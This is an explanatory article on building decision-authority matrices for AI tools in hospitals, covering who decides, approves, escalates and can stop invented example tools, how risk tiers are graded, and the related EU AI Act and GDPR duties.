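# Decision-authority matrices for AI-supported decisions in hospitals

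## What a decision-authority matrix is

A decision-authority matrix is a table that assigns each kind of decision in an organisation to the people who may make, approve, review or stop it. Hospitals already keep such tables for money, contracts and medicines. Their staff now also make decisions using the output of artificial intelligence (AI) tools. Watts, Newell and Ip report in *Governing AI in Ontario hospitals* (2026), the law firm Osler's guide for hospital boards, that AI in Ontario drafts clinical notes, flags deteriorating patients, reads medical images and schedules operating rooms. A matrix for AI-supported decisions lets a hospital settle in advance who has authority over each one, so that staff do not have to work it out when the decision arises.

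The matrix below and the three tools in it are invented examples. The ward deterioration alert reads vital signs and laboratory results, scores each patient's risk of suddenly getting worse, and pages a nurse when the score passes a set level. The discharge-date predictor estimates when each inpatient will go home, and the bed office uses those dates to place incoming patients. The follow-up agent reads clinic letters and test results, orders follow-up tests, and books the appointments for them.

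| Constructed tool | Who decides in the single case | Who approves the tool | Who is informed | What triggers escalation | Who can stop the tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ward deterioration alert | The nurse in charge decides whether to call a doctor; the doctor decides on treatment | The chief executive, on the AI committee's advice and with the senior medical officer's endorsement | The quality committee | Nurse and alert disagree about a patient who may be in danger | The nurse in charge, on the ward; the senior medical officer, across the hospital |
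| Discharge-date predictor | The treating doctor decides on discharge; the bed manager decides who gets the bed | The chief information officer | Ward managers and the chief operating officer | A doctor disputes a date after the bed office has promised the bed | The bed manager on duty |
| Follow-up agent | A clinician confirms each test; the agent books routine appointments alone | The governing board | The quality committee and the patient's family doctor | A result falls outside the agent's protocol, or the patient has refused the test | Any clinician, for their own patient; the chief information officer, across the hospital |

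### The people in the table

The governing board is the group of directors at the top of the hospital. It appoints the chief executive, who runs the hospital, and in the United States a federal rule (*42 CFR 482.12* in the Electronic Code of Federal Regulations) requires it to do so. The board's quality committee monitors the standard of care across the whole hospital rather than the work of one doctor. Ontario law requires every hospital to have such a committee, chaired by a voting director.

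The executives sit below the board. In the scheme that Watts and colleagues propose, the senior medical officer is an employed clinical executive who answers to the chief executive for clinical AI. The chief information officer is responsible for operational AI and for the list of every tool in use. An AI committee of senior managers reviews tools and advises the chief executive. The law firm recommends this committee, but no Ontario statute requires it.

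Job titles differ between hospitals, and some are easy to confuse. An Ontario hospital, for example, has a chief of staff as well as a senior medical officer. The chief of staff chairs the medical advisory committee, reports directly to the board on the practice of medicine, and may disagree with the senior medical officer about a tool. A hospital that copies another's matrix has to replace each role with a post that it has.

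### How the columns work

The "who decides" column covers a single choice, and the entry should be a role that someone fills at all hours. "The clinical team" is a poor entry because a team can disagree. Approval is a separate power, and whoever holds it allows the hospital to use the tool for a stated purpose but will probably never meet the patients whose care the tool affects.

People in the informed column have no veto. They are kept informed because those who delegate a power remain responsible for it. Allen and Wilde make this point in *Scheme of Reservation and Delegation of Powers to the Board* (2025), written for Doncaster and Bassetlaw Teaching Hospitals, an English National Health Service (NHS) trust. The board remains accountable for functions it has delegated, so it expects information about how officers carry them out.

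An escalation trigger is a condition, set in advance, that moves a decision to a higher authority. *A nursing perspective on human-AI collaboration in personalized breast cancer care pathways* proposes three: the system reports low confidence in its output, it is used outside the scope for which it was validated, or the clinician and the algorithm disagree where the outcome could be high-risk. A designated authority, such as a multidisciplinary team, then reviews the case. A nurse can always notice a disagreement, but she can act on low confidence only if the screen displays it. She can act on a breach of scope only if someone has told her what the scope is, for example that the alert she uses on a children's ward was tested on adults.

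Stop authority, in the last column, is the power to suspend a tool without first asking anyone else. *The EU AI Act*, a guidance article for healthcare facilities on the European Union's AI law, states that the people who oversee a high-risk system need both the authority and the technical means to deactivate it. If the nurse in charge has no way to switch off the deterioration alert, she can make little use of the stop authority the constructed matrix gives her.

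### Deployment decisions and case decisions

The table covers two kinds of decision. A deployment decision allows a hospital to use an AI tool for a stated purpose. The hospital makes it once, and again if the tool changes. Staff make case decisions throughout the day, each about one patient, bed, shift, payment or employee, with an AI output available to them.

In England, the government lets each hospital trust decide whether to deploy AI tools, including those that automate decisions. The health minister Zubir Ahmed confirmed this in a written answer of 20 January 2026, republished on the parliamentary records website Parallel Parliament as *Department of Health and Social Care* (2026). The trusts therefore write their own rules, and one trust's rules show what such rules tend to omit.

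*Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* (Underwood and Beech, 2026), written for the Doncaster trust, covers deployment fairly completely. The information governance and IT teams assess and authorise every request for an AI product. The service must complete a data protection impact assessment before it starts, and those buying the product must consult the clinical safety officer throughout. The policy gives much less detail about using the tool afterwards. Outputs "must be reviewed by a human", and an "appropriately qualified human" must be substantially involved, but the policy does not specify which human for which decision. It also calls for an agreed process for flagging concerns, but gives no named role the power to switch a tool off.

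Suppose a hospital with rules like these uses the constructed deterioration alert. At three in the morning, the alert gives a patient a low score, but the nurse thinks he looks grey and unwell. The junior doctor, who is busy elsewhere, reads the score over the phone and tells her to wait. Two qualified humans have now reviewed the output, but the policy doesn't specify whether the nurse may overrule the doctor's reliance on the score, or whom she should ring next.

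A decision-authority matrix adds to existing professional rules because it can also cover decisions that no physician signs. *Enhancing Physician Resilience to Generative AI* states the professional rule well: an AI output has no clinical authority of its own, and the physician interprets it, accepts, changes or rejects it, and signs off the consequential decisions. That rule works where a physician signs, but it gives little guidance to the night nurse and less to the bed manager, who belongs to no medical profession and whose choice about a bed may still leave a sick person waiting on a trolley. Nobody could list every bedside decision, so a matrix lists kinds of decision, which makes a far shorter list.

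*Risk and liability in the deployment of AI systems for surgery*, a white paper from the American surgical society SAGES, makes a similar division. It calls for hospitals to govern AI tools both as a whole collection and at the point of care. It compares point-of-care governance to the work of clinical pharmacists, who check how doctors use a drug on the wards long after the hospital has agreed to stock it.

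### Doing the task, deciding, and answering for it

*Agentic AI and related systems in nursing and nursing-adjacent work* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026), a review of 28 research reports, separates three ideas that hospital policies often conflate. Task execution is what a system does. Decision authority is the right to determine, approve, interrupt or carry out a course of care. Accountability is the duty to explain a decision, respond when it fails, investigate, tell the people affected and provide a remedy.

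One of the 28 reports that El Arab and colleagues cover describes a telephone system that prepared patients for medical procedures. The system made 1,606 calls to 1,431 patients, gave them approved instructions, recorded their answers and passed on qualifying concerns. It was not allowed to give advice on medication. A registered nurse reviewed every call and signed a record of the review. The nurse held authority over the task that the system carried out. The research does not establish who would have answered to a patient whom the system misinformed. El Arab and colleagues found no evaluation of accountability or redress after an AI error in any of the reports.

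Suppose the constructed follow-up agent orders a kidney test, a doctor confirms the order, and the agent then books the patient into the wrong clinic, where the result lies unread for two months. The agent both placed the order and made the booking. The doctor had authority over the test but not the booking, because the board had agreed that the agent could book alone. The chief executive would sensibly be accountable for the delay, since they can investigate, write to the patient and change the rule. The company that built the agent answers for its design, but it is not on the hospital's staff, so only the contract can bind it, not a row of the matrix.

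When such a row has a blank, responsibility tends to fall on whoever is closest to the decision. El Arab and colleagues worry that nurses could be held accountable for outputs that they had neither the information nor the authority to control. They present this as a concern drawn from their review, since no study has demonstrated it. They propose that anyone who is accountable should also have the authority and the practical capacity to control the risk, which a hospital can check for each row of the matrix.

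### The older instruments

The closest precedent for the matrix is the scheme of reservation and delegation, in which an NHS trust's board lists the decisions it keeps (reserved matters) and delegates the rest. In the Doncaster scheme, the chief finance officer authorises contracts for goods and services up to £500,000, and the chief executive those up to £1 million. Above £1 million, the chief executive needs the board's approval before acting. A new drug estimated to cost up to £25,000 a year goes to the Medicines Management Group, and a more expensive one goes to the chief executive, who must consult the group. Stockport NHS Foundation Trust's *Scheme of Reservation & Delegation* (2026) also has entries for new drugs and clinical trials.

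The Doncaster scheme also covers bed allocation, which is directly relevant to the discharge-date predictor. The chief operating officer decides on temporary changes, with advice from the head of patient flow. Out of hours, the executive on call decides, with advice from the clinical site manager. The chief executive decides on permanent changes. This entry is well drafted, and a matrix for AI can adopt it almost unchanged, with a named role, an adviser and an out-of-hours substitute. Allen and Wilde also state that where the scheme names no officer or committee, only the board in formal session may decide.

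The scheme's weakness is that most of its thresholds are sums of money. It also has no entry for AI. Judged by price alone, a £60,000 deterioration alert would need only the chief finance officer's approval, while a £1.2 million car park would go to the board. A hospital grading AI tools has to consider what a wrong output could do to a patient, which can't be judged from the price.

Medical staff by-laws are the American counterpart on the clinical side. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Condition of participation* (2020) requires a hospital to have an organised medical staff that is responsible for the quality of medical care and works under by-laws approved by the governing body. The Code's *42 C.F.R. Part 482* also requires the governing body to ensure that this staff is accountable to it for quality. Authority therefore reaches the wards through both the chief executive and the doctors'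 own organisation. An AI tool that managers buy and doctors use falls under both, so the constructed alert needs the senior medical officer's endorsement as well as the chief executive's approval. For the same reason, a hospital with by-laws should check its matrix against them.

The third source is the RACI chart, a project management table that gives each person one of four letters for each task: responsible (does the work), accountable (answers for the result), consulted, or informed. It suits the installation of the deterioration alert very well. The engineer is responsible, the chief information officer accountable, the senior medical officer consulted and the ward staff informed. The chart is less useful once the alert is running, because it has no letter for a person who may refuse an output or shut the tool down, and no place for the condition for escalating a decision. The matrix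 keeps the "informed" column and adds the missing ones.

### What AI adds

All of these instruments assume that decisions reach a person one at a time and can wait. AI tools break this assumption in several ways, most obviously through volume. If the constructed alert scored every patient once an hour in a hospital with 600 occupied beds, it would produce 14,400 scores a day. At one minute each, reviewing them would take 240 hours, or ten nurses working around the clock with no other duties. Staff cannot literally follow a rule that a human must review AI outputs at this volume, and they will quietly reinterpret it. *NAVIGATE‐AI Nursing Framework* proposes a more workable requirement, that the institution define when an AI-supported recommendation needs independent clinical verification and designate accountable roles for overseeing such decisions.

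A vendor can alter an AI model overnight, whereas a drug keeps its formula after the medicines group has approved it. Watts and colleagues put unannounced model changes first among the failures that follow a launch, because they invalidate whatever testing the hospital did. The other failures on their list are a ward routine that drifts away from the one in which the hospital approved the tool, monitoring that no named person is responsible for, and staff gradually using the tool for new purposes. Older schemes change more slowly. ESNEFT's *Board Report Summary Sheet* (2026), from an NHS trust in the east of England, reports on an annual review whose changes mostly concerned procurement law, with minor updates on matters such as carrying over annual leave. A yearly review is reasonable for leave rules but too slow for a model that its vendor updates every few weeks, so the matrix needs a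 trigger that reopens the deployment decision whenever the tool changes.

The hardest problem is that advice can settle a matter before anyone deliberates. Part of the cause is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny, even when it contradicts other evidence or one's own judgement. But this can also happen without bias. Suppose the discharge-date predictor gives Thursday for an elderly patient, and on Wednesday afternoon the bed office promises her bed to someone coming in for surgery. When the doctor sees her on Thursday morning, he still has full authority to keep her in, but doing so would now mean cancelling an operation. A matrix that assigns him the discharge decision describes his authority accurately, but he needed to use it on Wednesday, before the bed was promised. A rule about when the bed office may act on a predicted date would help him.

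Agentic AI, which carries out several steps across hospital systems without a person authorising each one, increases the risk further. Watts and colleagues say the board itself should approve any such tool. For the tool's row in the matrix, *Clinical Artificial Intelligence Agents in Nephrology* recommends explicit thresholds for each task, setting out what an agent may do alone, what a clinician must confirm and what must go to a higher authority. The follow-up agent in the constructed example has such a split between appointments and tests.

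The word "agent" is a bad guide to which tools need this treatment. El Arab and colleagues looked for systems whose makers used this kind of language, then checked 28 reports for three behaviours: taking more than one action in sequence towards a goal, changing the next step in response to new information, and using that information to decide on an outside tool, an action or a handover. Thirteen reports showed all three, eleven clearly lacked at least one, and four were too vague to judge. A hospital that sorts its tools by the vendor's description could require board approval for a scripted chatbot but let the chief information officer alone approve a "scheduling assistant" that orders blood tests. Someone therefore has to watch the tool work and write down what it does before anyone fills in its row of the matrix.

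## Listing the decisions and grading their risk

A hospital filling in a matrix will probably begin with a list of its AI products. In September 2022, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, began asking hospital chief executives for such a list. According to Duke University (2024), he wanted it to cover every commercial decision-making tool they used for clinical support, population health, operations or payment, and to give each tool's purpose, any related policies or training, and a contact.

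A product list is a useful start, but one product can inform several decisions with different risks. Suppose three people use the same date from a discharge-date predictor. The ward pharmacist uses it to decide when to make up the take-home medicines, and a wrong date wastes half an hour of her time. The social worker uses it to book home carers, and a wrong date can leave a frail patient at home without care. The bed office uses it to promise the bed to another patient, whose operation may be cancelled if the date is wrong. A single entry reading "discharge predictor, patient flow" would give all three decisions the same grade.

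In *AI and Human Oversight*, Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025) recommend first identifying the situation in which people will use the AI, then assessing the risk there, and only then choosing the form of human oversight. *Large language models in healthcare*, a scoping review, applies this idea to one technology. It puts administrative drafting in the lowest tier, clinical notes and decision-support drafts that a clinician must sign in the middle, and systems that influence diagnosis or treatment at the top. If a hospital licensed one language model for all three uses, the same product would have three different risk grades.

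### Building the rows

The compiler takes each output of a tool, follows it to everyone who sees it, and asks what they do differently because of it. Each different action is a candidate row. It helps to watch a shift as well as interview the manager, since staff may rely on an output that nobody meant them to have. The compiler can merge two candidate rows if they have the same deciding role, action, and worst likely consequence. Without some merging, the list soon becomes too long to use.

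Each row then needs six facts. The entries below are for the constructed tools.

| Decision | Output | User | Action it can lead to | People affected | Time available | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether to call a doctor | Alert's risk score and page | Nurse in charge | Urgent review, or none | The patient, and others who need the same doctor | Minutes | Routine observations and the nurse's judgement |
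| Whether to promise a bed | Predicted discharge date | Bed manager | Another patient's admission | The patient in the bed and the patient waiting for it | Hours | The ward's own estimate each morning |
| When home care starts | Predicted discharge date | Social worker | Carers' first visit | The patient and family | A day or two | A phone call to the ward |
| Whether to order a follow-up test | Agent's draft order | Clinician | A blood test or scan | The patient | Days | The clinician orders from the clinic letter |
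| When to book the appointment | Agent's booking | None: the agent acts alone | A place in a clinic | The patient, and whoever else needed the slot | Days to weeks | Booking clerks |

The "people affected" column often includes someone the output does not describe, such as a patient waiting for the bed. The time column shows which kinds of review are possible, because a committee cannot advise on a decision that a nurse has to make in five minutes. The fallback column lists what staff do when the tool is off. If that cell is blank, few people will use their power to stop the tool, because they have nothing to replace it with.

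Standard AI inventories record different things from a decision matrix. The template from Watts and colleagues has seven fields: an identifier and lifecycle stage, the risk tier, named owners, the vendor and contract, the conditions of approval, a monitoring summary, and the next review date. These help a hospital manage a tool it has already bought, but none of them records the decision, the time available or the fallback. *Project Management and AI Portfolio Governance*, written for academic medical centres, has an intake checklist that comes closer, covering the clinical need, the patient population and the volume of decisions. The paper claims that tools without an owner fail however good the technology is, so the checklist also requires a named champion for every project. A hospital can keep one inventory entry per tool and one matrix row per decision, and link them by the tool's identifier.

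### The Osler streams and tiers

An Ontario hospital engaged Michael Watts, who chairs Osler's health industry group, to help its board prepare for an accreditation survey. He compared the hospital's by-laws, policies and committee terms with the standards of Accreditation Canada and of the Healthcare Insurance Reciprocal of Canada. Neither organization's standards identified AI as a matter for the board to oversee, so he began the July 2026 guide. His co-authors, Susan Newell and Sam Ip, are partners in the firm's health and technology practices. Watts discloses that he relied heavily on AI for the research and drafting, and states that the human authors verified every fact and source.

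The guide's governance scheme is an untested proposal. The guide calls it a sample and tells hospitals to have their own lawyers, privacy officer and medical staff review every provision. It adapts the tiers from the EU AI Act and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's risk management framework.

The scheme divides AI tools into two streams. Operational AI covers patient flow, scheduling, beds, staffing, supplies and administration, and does not directly make clinical decisions. Clinical AI covers tools with a direct clinical interface, including deterioration prediction, imaging, decision support, patient-facing tools, research AI, and scribes that listen to a consultation and draft the note.

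Each tool also gets one of four deployment tiers:

- Tier 1 is operational AI that supports the running of the hospital.
- Tier 2 is AI that informs a clinical decision without producing an autonomous clinical output, such as deterioration monitoring.
- Tier 3 is AI that produces diagnoses or clinical recommendations autonomously, together with regulated software that counts as a medical device.
- Tier 4 is agentic AI working across clinical systems, together with the highest-risk device software.

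The tier therefore rises as a tool gets closer to clinical decisions and as it gains autonomy. The constructed predictor is in tier 1, the alert in tier 2 and the follow-up agent in tier 4, so each has a different approver in the matrix.

The tier definitions depend much less on severity and irreversibility, as one of the guide's cases shows. Researchers at the University of Waterloo and Toronto's University Health Network are developing a laser device that identifies the type of a brain or spinal tumour in about ten seconds during surgery. The surgeon may then cut based on the result. Watts and colleagues put this device at the upper end of tier 3 and call for the most rigorous tier 3 safeguards, including a documented fallback. The constructed agent, which mostly books clinic appointments, is one tier higher. This ordering makes more sense if the board is mainly worried about losing control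 of a system than if it is worried about the harm from one wrong answer.

Some tools also fit the definitions poorly. No tier definition mentions scribes, although the guide treats them as clinical AI. The sample policy provides for operational tools in tier 2 but defines that tier entirely in clinical terms. If Health Canada licensed the constructed alert as a medical device, it would meet the definitions of both tier 2 and tier 3. A hospital adopting the scheme should write down how it resolves such cases, or two reviewers may grade the same tool differently.

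### A scheme that ranks the tools differently

*Navigating Healthcare AI Governance* proposes a numeric score built from three dimensions of risk and divides it into five tiers, from 0 to 4. Appointment reminders fall in tier 0, medical transcription in tier 1, and AI-assisted radiology screening in tier 2. Tools that predict deterioration in intensive care fall in tier 3, because they directly affect how staff manage the patient. Tier 4 is for systems that decide autonomously or nearly so.

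The Osler guide ranks imaging and deterioration tools the other way round. It lists software that marks suspicious lesions on screening mammograms as a typical tier 3 tool and puts deterioration monitoring in tier 2. Neither ranking is obviously wrong. Osler's tiers depend on whether the software itself produces something like a diagnosis, while the other scheme gives more weight to how directly the output changes a patient's care.

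*A comprehensive survey of AI agents in healthcare* differs even more from Osler, because it grades agents by how severe and direct the harm could be and puts administrative agents in the lowest of its four levels. The constructed agent's booking work would start at that lowest level, whereas the whole agent falls in the top tier under Osler's definition. A tier number copied from another hospital therefore means little without the definitions behind it.

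Some health systems use simpler scales. In Becker's Hospital Review's *How do hospitals define ‘safe to deploy’ for AI?*, Mark Mabus of Parkview Health in Indiana describes sorting tools into high, medium and low risk, with rigorous validation for those that influence diagnosis or treatment and lighter review for scheduling assistants. The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI, 2026) released the third version of its risk categorisation tool in September. Michigan Medicine's *Clinical Intelligence Committee Charter* has no risk tiers, and one committee endorses or defers clinical and operational tools through the same process.

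### Adding the scores or taking the highest

A hospital can also score each tool on separate factors. This example uses four, each scored from 1 to 4. Severity runs from inconvenience (1) to death (4). Irreversibility measures how hard it is to catch and undo an error before the damage is permanent. Autonomy runs from displaying information (1) to acting with no human check (4). The number of people affected runs from a handful of patients (1) to inpatients and outpatients across the hospital (4).

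Other published schemes support the less obvious choices. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) classifies each use of AI partly by how easily errors can be reversed. *Traffic Light Coding System for Engaging With AI in Surgery*, an Australian proposal, explains that scale matters even for administrative software, because a purchasing error that disrupts care at one hospital does much more damage in a system that buys for a whole state.

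The table adds a fourth hypothetical tool, a calculator that suggests chemotherapy doses for a few children a year. A pharmacist recalculates every dose before anyone prepares the drug. Under the adding rule, a total of 4 to 7 is tier 1, 8 to 10 is tier 2, 11 to 13 is tier 3, and 14 to 16 is tier 4.

| Constructed tool | Severity | Irreversibility | Autonomy | People | Total | Tier by adding | Tier by highest score | Tier by Osler's definitions |
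|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterioration alert | 4 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 12 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Discharge-date predictor | 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 8 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Follow-up agent | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 13 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Dose calculator | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 7 | 1 | 4 | 2 |

The scores are judgements, so it helps to check how much the tiers depend on them. For example, people disagree about whether bed tools deserve a low grade. Raising the predictor's severity score from 2 to 3 brings its total to 9, but its tier stays the same whether tiers are set by the total or by the highest score.

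Adding the scores can hide a serious risk. The dose calculator totals 7 out of 16, which puts it in the lowest tier, although a wrong dose could kill a child. A point of severity counts the same as a point of anything else, so low scores for numbers and autonomy offset the 4 for severity. The highest-score rule puts the calculator in the top tier because of that 4.

Published rules that add up scores can produce the same result. *ONRAMP-AI-VRAR*, a protocol for AI-enabled immersive psychotherapy, adds seven factors, each scored from 0 to 3, and assigns the lightest oversight to totals of 7 or less. Suppose a single-site pilot treats suicidal patients (3 for clinical risk) with software that decides by itself when to intensify the exposure (3 for autonomy). The pilot phase adds 1. The other factors score 0 if the pilot has fewer than 25 users a month, holds only minimal data, and has a trained,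 well-funded team. The total is then 7, so by the sum alone the pilot gets the lightest oversight.

Liu, Saxena and Asthana (2026) designed the *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* to prevent a low average from hiding a serious risk. They score AI agents from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions, and a single 3 puts an agent in the high-risk tier. An agent with one 3 and eleven 1s averages about 1.17, which an average-based rule would probably treat as low risk. They also use the average to separate medium from low risk, but it never changes the result, because under their thresholds a single 2 already makes an agent medium risk.

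The highest-score rule, however, puts too many tools in the top tier. Four factors with four possible scores give 256 combinations, and 175 of them contain at least one 4. If every combination were equally common, the rule would put 68% of tools in the top tier, whereas adding the scores would put 6% there (15 combinations). Real tools aren't spread evenly, but the rule becomes stricter with every added factor. In the ARC scheme, handling regulated data is enough for a 3. Since privacy law regulates patient records, nearly every agent that reads them would count as high risk, whatever its task.

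Michigan Medicine's committee meets for an hour and a half each month, or 18 hours a year before any extra meetings. Split evenly among sixty tools, that would be 18 minutes each. If most of the tools are in the top tier, the committee can no longer use the grade to decide which ones to spend longer on.

The highest-score rule also doesn't account for safeguards. The pharmacist's check makes the dose calculator much safer, but the tool would be in the same tier without it. Adding the scores does account for the check, but it also lets a department reach a lower tier by arguing a few scores down by a point each. Taking two points off the constructed alert's total would move it from tier 3 to tier 2.

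A reasonable compromise is to add the scores and then set a floor, so that any tool with a severity of 4 is at least tier 3. The alert stays in tier 3, the dose calculator moves up to tier 3, and the predictor stays in tier 2. The hospital can keep Osler's rule for agentic AI as a second floor, which puts the follow-up agent in tier 4. The board still has to use its own judgment to set the floors.

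A legal classification should have its own column and not be added into the risk score. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026) examines software that sorts scans for a radiologist and concludes that it remains legally high-risk in the EU even if the organisation measures the remaining risk as low. A hospital's own score can justify more scrutiny than the law requires, but not less.

### Common grading errors

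The easiest mistake is to grade a tool by its vendor's label, such as "scheduling assistant", which a scale like Parkview's treats as low-risk. Grading each decision in its own row prevents this. For the hypothetical follow-up agent, the reviewer has to grade "whether to order a follow-up test" separately from "when to book the appointment". The highest-risk decision then determines the tool's deployment tier.

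Even when a tool's risk has been graded correctly, its use can also spread beyond what the grading covered. The American Medical Association's *Right processes, people are critical to health AI implementation* describes a doctor who opened a young patient's chart and saw that a new tool had given the patient an 85% risk of dying. The doctor knew this was wrong. The software was working as built, but nobody had tested it on children, and the hospital had forgotten to limit the display to adults.

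This kind of spread can be hard to see from the IT department. Suppose the hospital approves the constructed alert to prompt nurses, and six months later the intensive care team starts using its scores to choose who gets the last bed. No code has changed and the vendor has nothing to report, but the decision, the user and the people affected are all new, so the inventory needs another row with its own grade. Somebody has to return to the wards periodically to compare what staff do with the inventory.

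New features in existing software are a third source of error, because the hospital buys nothing and so nobody fills in an intake form. Gradual additions can also blur the line between low and medium risk, according to the surgical traffic-light proposal. North East and North Cumbria ICB, the board that plans NHS services in that part of England, applies its *Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) and approval Policy* (2026) to software that uses AI as its primary "or any secondary function". If a supplier adds generative AI to an existing system, the system's named owner must make sure it complies with the policy. A hospital could copy this rule and require the owner to read the release notes for every upgrade.

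### When to grade again

Watts and colleagues write that a material change in a tool's autonomy, intended use, or underlying model can require a new grade and a new approval. In their sample policy, such a change "may require" reclassification, but their inventory template requires a review of the tier whenever the scope or the system materially changes. The template's wording is better for a matrix because "may" leaves open who decides whether to review the tier. Liu and colleagues would also reassess an agent when it gains new tools or moves to a new setting.

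If the constructed agent began placing test orders without a clinician's confirmation, its autonomy score would rise from 3 to 4 and its total from 13 to 14. This would move it from tier 3 to tier 4 if the hospital adds the scores, but its tier would not change under the highest-score rule, because it already scores 4 for the number of people affected. A hospital using the highest-score rule therefore needs to reopen approval when any single score rises, even if the tier stays the same.

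A change of intended use works similarly. If the hospital extended the dose calculator to every cancer patient, the score for number of patients affected might rise from 1 to 3 and the total from 7 to 9. The pharmacist's check would also be harder to sustain, with dozens of doses to recalculate a day instead of a few a year. Autonomy and irreversibility would need rescoring too, because both scores depended on that check.

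A new underlying model needs its own local test even if all four scores and the tier stay the same, because the hospital's earlier results may no longer apply. *Generative AI and large language models in medicine*, a journal editorial, notes that generative systems can already give different answers to the same question, and that model updates add instability over time. Michigan Medicine's committee can have a new model run in the background for six months before deciding whether to use it in a clinical workflow. If the vendor replaced the model in the fifth month, most of that evidence would be about software the hospital no longer had.

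Watts and colleagues want the reassessment done before a change takes effect. For a vendor's update, that depends on a contract that requires the vendor to give notice early enough for the hospital to run the test.

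## Decisions the law already assigns to a person

Once a hospital has listed and graded its decisions, it should mark the cells that the law already fills. Some rules name the profession that must decide. More often, a rule requires only that a competent person oversee the tool, or that a machine not decide alone, so the hospital still has to choose the person. A few uses are illegal, and nobody in the hospital, including the board, can approve them.

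### High-risk tools in the European Union

Most duties in the EU's AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) apply to systems that the Act classes as high-risk. A hospital tool can fall into that class if its use is listed in Annex III, which includes emergency triage and hiring. Software is also high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and product safety law requires an outside body to assess it before sale.

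The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus, postponed the duties on both routes. It entered into force on 27 July, according to the National Law Review. Compliance guides from before that date give the wrong deadlines. For example, *The EU AI Act*, published in June, gives August 2026 as the deadline for high-risk systems.

| Use in a hospital | Route | Duties apply from |
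|---|---|---|
| Deciding which emergency patients staff see first | Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| Selecting job applicants, deciding on promotion or dismissal, or giving out tasks according to personal traits or behaviour | Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| Deciding, for a public authority, who is eligible for public healthcare | Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| Diagnostic imaging, decision support and other device software that needs outside assessment | Product law | 2 August 2028 |
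| Scheduling appointments or managing stock | Neither | No high-risk duties |

The final compromise kept medical devices under both the AI Act and device law, although the device industry had lobbied for a separate path and the European Parliament had proposed one. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, most AI device software is automatically high-risk because it needs an outside assessment. The exception is a narrow group of devices that manufacturers may certify themselves. The 2028 date could still change, because the Commission proposed in December 2025 to make device law the main framework and limit how far the AI Act applies to devices.

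The hypothetical deterioration alert would probably count as a medical device, so the rules would apply to it from August 2028. The discharge-date predictor probably falls outside both routes while the bed office uses it only for planning. If the emergency department used its predicted dates to decide which patients to see first, it would come close to the triage entry. The follow-up agent's bookings look like ordinary scheduling, but its test orders look like decision support. A triage tool may also be a medical device, in which case the hospital would be wise to plan for the earlier date.

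Deciding whether a tool is legally high-risk should have its own row in the matrix, with a named approver. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, says that most teams have opinions about classification but few have an approved written decision, and that "it is just a chatbot" is not a legal analysis. The legal class, like the hospital's own risk grade, depends on the tool's purpose and use.

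The high-risk duties apply differently to tools already in use. Suppose a public hospital and a private one both install the constructed alert in 2027, and the vendor never significantly changes its design. The public hospital must comply by 2 August 2030 if it counts as a public authority, but the private one may never have to comply for that alert. Even so, it would make little sense to give nurses authority over a newer alert but not over the older one on the same ward.

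### What Articles 14 and 26 require

Article 14 of the AI Act sets design requirements for high-risk systems, which fall mostly on the manufacturer. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. *Article 26*, as published by the European Commission, requires the deployer, here the hospital, to assign oversight to "natural persons who have the necessary competence, training and authority", and to support them.

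Neither article specifies which clinician must make the case decision. The Act leaves hospitals free to organise their own staff, so they can choose whom to enter in that cell of the matrix, but it must be a person. For oversight, "nurse in charge of the ward" is a valid entry if whoever holds the post on a given night has had the training, but "AI committee" probably is not.

Article 26 requires more than a signature. IAPP reports that teams asked to show who oversees a system point to an organisational chart and assume that is enough. The chart shows who reports to whom, but not whether the night nurse knows what the alert was tested on or has permission to silence it. Training records, a rota and the software's access settings would be better evidence.

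Article 26 also makes some decisions in the stop column mandatory. If the hospital has reason to think that a tool may present a risk even when staff follow the instructions, it must suspend use and inform the supplier and the market regulator without undue delay. After a serious incident, it must tell the manufacturer first, then the importer or distributor and the regulator. A hospital would struggle to do this on time if only a committee that meets monthly could stop the use of a tool.

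Several smaller duties fill in other columns:

- The hospital must keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, if it controls them.
- Before using a high-risk system on its workforce, it must inform the affected workers and their representatives.
- It must tell people when an Annex III system makes or assists decisions about them. This covers a patient in emergency triage, but not one whose scan goes through device software that Annex III doesn't list.
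- A public authority may not use a system that belongs in the EU database if nobody has registered it there.

The Omnibus softened the general duty to train staff in AI. Hospitals must now take measures that support AI literacy, but they need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. Article 26 did not change, so the stricter standard still applies to the people who oversee high-risk tools. The Commission must also specify, by August 2027, which AI Act requirements it will limit for devices whose own law gives equal protection. It may limit Article 14, which could exempt manufacturers from part of the AI Act's design rule, but it cannot limit Article 26, so hospitals must still appoint overseers.

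### Uses nobody may approve

The AI Act has banned some practices since February 2025. It prohibits software that infers employees' emotions at work, unless the purpose is medical or safety-related, and a hospital could break this ban by accident. For example, a "staff wellbeing" camera that scores nurses' moods for their managers would be hard to defend. *The EU AI Act* gives a clinical example of another banned practice, a system that uses hidden persuasive cues to make patients take their medicines. Openly explained rewards for healthy behaviour remain legal.

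From 2 December 2026, the Act will also ban systems that create realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their explicit consent. The recitals to the Omnibus, which explain its purpose, allow for medical work, including anatomical simulations and mammograms, and for diagnosing and treating a patient who cannot consent, for instance in an emergency.

### Solely automated decisions

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies regardless of an AI tool's risk class. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. The exceptions cover contracts, authorisation in law and explicit consent. Even then, the decision can use health data only with explicit consent or for a substantial public interest with a basis in law. Under the contract and consent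 exceptions, the person can still ask for a human to intervene and can contest the decision.

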